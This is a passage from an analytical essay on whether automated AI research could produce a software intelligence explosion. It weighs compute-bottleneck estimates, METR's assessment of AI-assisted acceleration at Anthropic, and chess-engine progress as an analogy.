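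Davidson also considers the ceilings implausible. He asked AI researchers what unlimited talent could do with today's chips, such as running smaller experiments and optimising every piece of code. After those conversations, he finds it hard to believe that progress could not go ten times faster. A washing-machine factory offers fewer such opportunities, so manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. The formula also assumes that research stalls whenever one input runs short. But AI might improve by several routes, and researchers need only one that doesn't require experiments with a lot of computing power. These points are reasonable but rest on judgment about a situation nobody has seen, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can simply accept the low ceiling.

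Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. An explosion here means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has been improving about sixfold a year. At that rate a 100,000-fold gain takes 6.4 years, so achieving it in one year would require software progress to average 6.4 times its recent pace. With equal weights, a ρ of −0.4 rules this out because it limits software progress to 5.7 times its recent pace.

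A ρ of −0.2 does not rule it out, but the ceiling limits only the starting pace. Once extra researchers no longer help, progress slows as improvements get harder to find. The outcome then depends on the exponent β, which measures how quickly progress gets harder. If research ran at the 32-fold ceiling from the first day, the 100,000-fold gain would take almost nine years with Stockfish's β of 0.476. It would take about 14 months with a β of 0.25, which follows from the r of 1.2 and the exponent of 0.3 used earlier for AI research. Davidson's 10% to 40% looks reasonable given how much the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows well.

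### Do experiments get cheaper?

All of this assumes that a fixed supply of chips limits researchers to a fixed number of experiments. Davidson's best argument is that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many systems of a given ability, so researchers can run twice as many experiments on such systems.

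If A is the efficiency of the software, as before, the chips now supply A times as many experiments and A times as much labour. Doubling both inputs in the CES formula doubles its output, so research effort grows in proportion to A whatever the value of ρ. The condition for acceleration is then that r exceeds 1, the same as without any bottleneck.

The obvious reply is that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the systems they are meant to improve. As software gets better, companies train stronger systems instead of using less computing power to train last year's, so an experiment at, say, a hundredth of the new system's size takes as much computing power as before. Davidson answers that over ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments near that size fell considerably, yet progress in algorithms didn't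 slow down. But if some ideas help more at larger scales, the growth in training runs would have added to measured progress and could have hidden a slowdown in finding new ideas.

Chess gives some support to the view that small experiments are enough. Fishtest first tests each patch in games hundreds of times shorter than tournament games, yet engines improved this way have done well at every time limit. The developers still require a second round of longer games, because some patches that help with a ten-second limit don't help with a sixty-second one. Small experiments may be less useful for language models, since researchers have found that some of the most important ideas in that field do little at small scale.

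### What AI companies bought

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the trade-off between compute and researchers in AI research itself, using how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company will buy much more compute per researcher if it can easily replace one with the other, but will hardly change the mix if it needs them in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage increase in compute per researcher for each 1% fall in the relative price of compute. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so there is a ceiling if σ is below 1 and no ceiling if it is above 1.

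Whitfill and Wu got two very different estimates of σ. When they used compute itself as the input, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.68 after allowing for errors in the data. Compute had become much cheaper, and companies had bought so much more of it that researchers and compute looked like good substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30. Those experiments had become more expensive as models grew, and companies had paid for them anyway.

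A negative σ is impossible in this model, so the second estimate is best read as zero, meaning that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Even if σ were about 0.49, the top of the estimate's 95% range, unlimited researchers could only double the pace of progress, assuming researchers and experiments are weighted equally.

Whitfill and Wu preferred the estimate based on large experiments and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, but they changed their views only a little. The data are a good reason for caution. They had one figure for the ratio between research compute and training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the estimate is weak evidence of how companies would respond if it did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make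 the estimate badly wrong. A critic also calculated that their method implied only about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI over two years, although the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill answered that such an error wouldn't bias σ if it was unrelated to prices, but agreed that it was a reason for more uncertainty.

Davidson pointed out to Whitfill that better software can reduce the computing power an experiment needs. Whitfill worked through the equations and agreed. If software makes both experiments and AI labour more efficient, σ matters only when one of the two kinds of efficiency has high enough returns to accelerate by itself and the other doesn't. Whitfill said this changed his view. The disagreement therefore moved from the value of ρ to whether researchers can learn enough from experiments on systems of a fixed ability.

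### The case for settling it by experiment

Ho and Whitfill, writing later for Epoch AI, argued that existing data can't settle the question. They estimated r for language models from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The company's spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled. In combining the two inputs, they gave compute about two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. (In 2024 OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which would make the share 59%.) With the two-thirds weight, research inputs grew 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r just under 1.

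On fixed hardware the result is much lower. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, automated researchers expand only labour, which is a third of the inputs. The number that has to exceed 1 is therefore a third of r, or about 0.3. The same correction would also bring the estimates for image recognition and reinforcement learning below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter for the same reason, from 4 to 3. The two corrections differ mostly in whether experiments need less computing power as software improves, so they are not competing estimates of the same quantity.

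Ho and Whitfill distrust their own figure too. It leaves out research at universities and other companies, which OpenAI could use for free, and it assumes that software improved at a steady rate. They also point out that the law of motion comes from economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It predicts an immediate leap from a sudden thousandfold increase because it ignores the time that experiments take.

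Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and see how much each group discovers. It could test how well algorithms found in small training runs carry over to large ones, or train models on old and new data to see how much of the progress comes from data. These experiments would measure ρ and the value of small tests far more directly than accounts and published papers can. But only a few companies can afford to test ideas at the largest scale, and Ho and Whitfill don't expect the experiments to resolve everything.

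### Language models and scale

Experiments with language models offer some evidence on ideas that help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, compares a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of language network, at various amounts of training compute. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations, meaning that the LSTM would have needed 6.3 times the compute to match it, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues to 10²³ operations, about the training compute of the largest models the paper considers, the transformer and the improvements that followed it are equivalent to more than 20,000 times the compute.

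As in the chess reruns, the value of new software depends on the machine. The 20,000-fold gain, or 14 doublings, works out at 2.23-fold a year, which implies a period of about 12 years. Over those years, someone limited to 10¹⁵ operations would have gained fewer than three doublings, or about 16% a year, and so missed more than four fifths of the doublings available at the large scale.

The figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation, however. None of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ operations, and those with LSTMs stayed below 10¹⁷, so the estimate applies to a scale about a million times larger than any LSTM experiment. Most of the gain comes from two changes: the switch to transformers and "Chinchilla" rebalancing, which uses more of the training compute for data and less for making the network larger. The remaining improvements were small and worked about equally well at every scale.

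*LLM-e Guess* (2025) describes a smaller test of the same distinction. It sorts innovations into those that help at any scale, such as a better way of encoding the order of words, and those that should help mainly at high compute, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The researchers trained a scaled-down version of GPT-2, an early language model, with different combinations of these innovations. The first type gave up to a 3.5-fold compute-equivalent gain, which is substantial for a group that can't get more hardware. The second type did little at this size or made the model worse. The test used a single small model, so finding the scale at which the second type begins to help would require larger ones.

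Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this lowers the odds of an explosion but expects the effect to be small because of how companies probably measure their progress. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, the company records a gain of 3.3 times. To measure its gain on fixed hardware, it would need to train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times.

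The numbers are invented, but they show why a comparison with last year's algorithms inflates the figure less than a comparison with an LSTM. Last year's algorithms already include the transformer, so further benefits from making transformers larger don't count as new software. Only ideas from the past year can inflate the figure, and only by as much as one year's growth in compute adds to their value. In the example, this removes about a quarter of the doublings, which would reduce r by a quarter. Because r is so close to 1, even that could change the forecast. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the comparison, which they could make with data they probably have.

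### Progress with little growth in training compute

Estimates of how fast language models are becoming more efficient vary widely. Epoch AI's collection of estimates for the first stage of training ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess for all stages of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The sixfold estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* falls within that range. Researchers outside the companies often have to guess how much compute went into a model, and they can measure its ability only with tests on which later models soon score near the maximum.

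Much of the gain may come from data rather than algorithms. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train BERT, though BERT had to be trained first. Epoch AI suspects that filtered and artificial data, together with ideas that help at large scale, explain a large part of recent progress, but that neither fully accounts for the numbers.

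Kaplan (2026), in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The largest model may have used more, since the claim covers most of the year's models but not all.

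This is strong evidence against the view that capabilities can grow only as fast as training runs do. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If those errors grew over time, outsiders have credited compute with some progress that came from software, and their estimates of the rate of software progress are too low. But Anthropic also uses compute for experiments to decide what to train, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's figures don't show that progress can continue without growing amounts of testing.

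### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI systems already do part of AI research, so an outside evaluator has been able to look for early signs that they are speeding it up. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

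The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published version, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only the weaker part of the case.

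In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR ruled out growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company buys more compute to test their extra ideas. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration, which reduces AI's share from 80% to 44%.

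In the same model, if AI doubles the researchers' output and the company doubles its experimental compute to match, progress goes twice as fast. With fixed hardware, it goes only 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic can keep buying chips during that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the lack of visible bottlenecks one of the main findings but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

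A rival explanation, which doesn't require feedback from AI, is that in 2024 companies began training models at large scale to reason step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the same time. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar, single acceleration in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same kind of training later. This would also help explain why METR's estimate is lower when other companies are included.

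A new training method raises the pace once, whereas help from AI should keep raising it as the AI improves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration compounds, because with an r below 1, AI assistance could double the pace of research and the effect would still fade on fixed hardware.

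### How well games represent AI research

Games differ from AI research in ways that bias a forecast in both directions. Chess engines have had the same goal since the 1950s, so their developers can't switch to an easier problem when improvements become scarce, while AI researchers often move on to tasks that have received little effort. Returns to research could therefore fall faster in chess, and Stockfish's r of 0.825 may be too low for AI as a whole.

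But chess programs are easier to test than general AI systems. Fishtest can detect a gain of one Elo point from short games. Nobody can measure a small improvement in an AI system's scientific judgment this way, and testing a change that matters only in the largest models may require a very expensive training run. METR's result has a similar limit, since much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. If research on such tasks speeds up first, neither chess nor METR's benchmarks will show how slowly other research is moving.

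Chess teams are also small, and volunteers have given Stockfish's few regular developers tens of thousands of processor cores. An AI company spends comparable amounts on researchers and on the compute for their experiments. In the CES formula, extra labour helps most where compute is plentiful relative to labour. Adding automated researchers might therefore help Stockfish more than it would help an AI company, where researchers already compete for chips.

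Game programs make most of their own training data by playing. When Stockfish's networks learn from Leela, the data still come from an engine's computation. Language models learned first from human writing, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. If part of software progress comes from buying expert knowledge, AI systems will need a substitute for that knowledge before they can continue the progress on their own. The history of games offers almost no evidence about how hard it is to find one.

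Choosing chess may itself bias the answer, since its long, steady record leaves little room for breakthroughs. A commenter raised this objection under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and claimed that in some other fields, a single paper had cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano knew of very few such cases in problems people already cared about, and thought that machine learning, too, progressed mostly by accumulating small tricks.

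Go partly supports both sides. AlphaGo and its successors introduced several ideas worth hundreds of points each, so breakthroughs are still possible in a board game with a long record. But another commenter attributed the jump mostly to hardware that had made large neural networks practical, since the search methods and the theory were old. A forecaster looking for examples of sudden progress from software alone therefore can't simply count that jump.

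Christiano replied more broadly that patterns found in several fields are evidence about the next one, even if chess doesn't closely resemble AI research. He thought chess differs from image recognition mainly because it has kept the same measure of performance, which makes its data cleaner but doesn't make it a worse analogy. He expected someone who learns the facts about many fields to forecast better than someone who dismisses each one as a special case.

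The estimates of r allow a rough version of this comparison. They range from 0.8 for Stockfish to 3.5 for SAT solvers, with the other three fields between 1 and 1.6. Chess has the best data but the lowest value, so a forecast based on it alone would probably be too pessimistic about software. Given this spread, r for a new field could easily be above or below 1.

Looking at more fields can average out the peculiarities of chess, but it can't remove a bias they share, which is that researchers in all five had better computers each year. Rerunning programs at the old level of compute removes part of this bias, because new SAT solvers and chess engines beat old ones even with that compute. But programmers found those gains with the help of newer machines.

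The randomized trial that Ho and Whitfill want for AI companies would cost far less in chess. Stockfish's developers could divide Fishtest's computers among several teams, hold each team's share constant for a year, and give some teams many more AI systems to write patches. Compute for testing would be a weak bottleneck, at least in chess, if the teams with more AI systems kept pulling ahead on the same number of cores, and a strong one if all the teams ended up waiting for tests to run.
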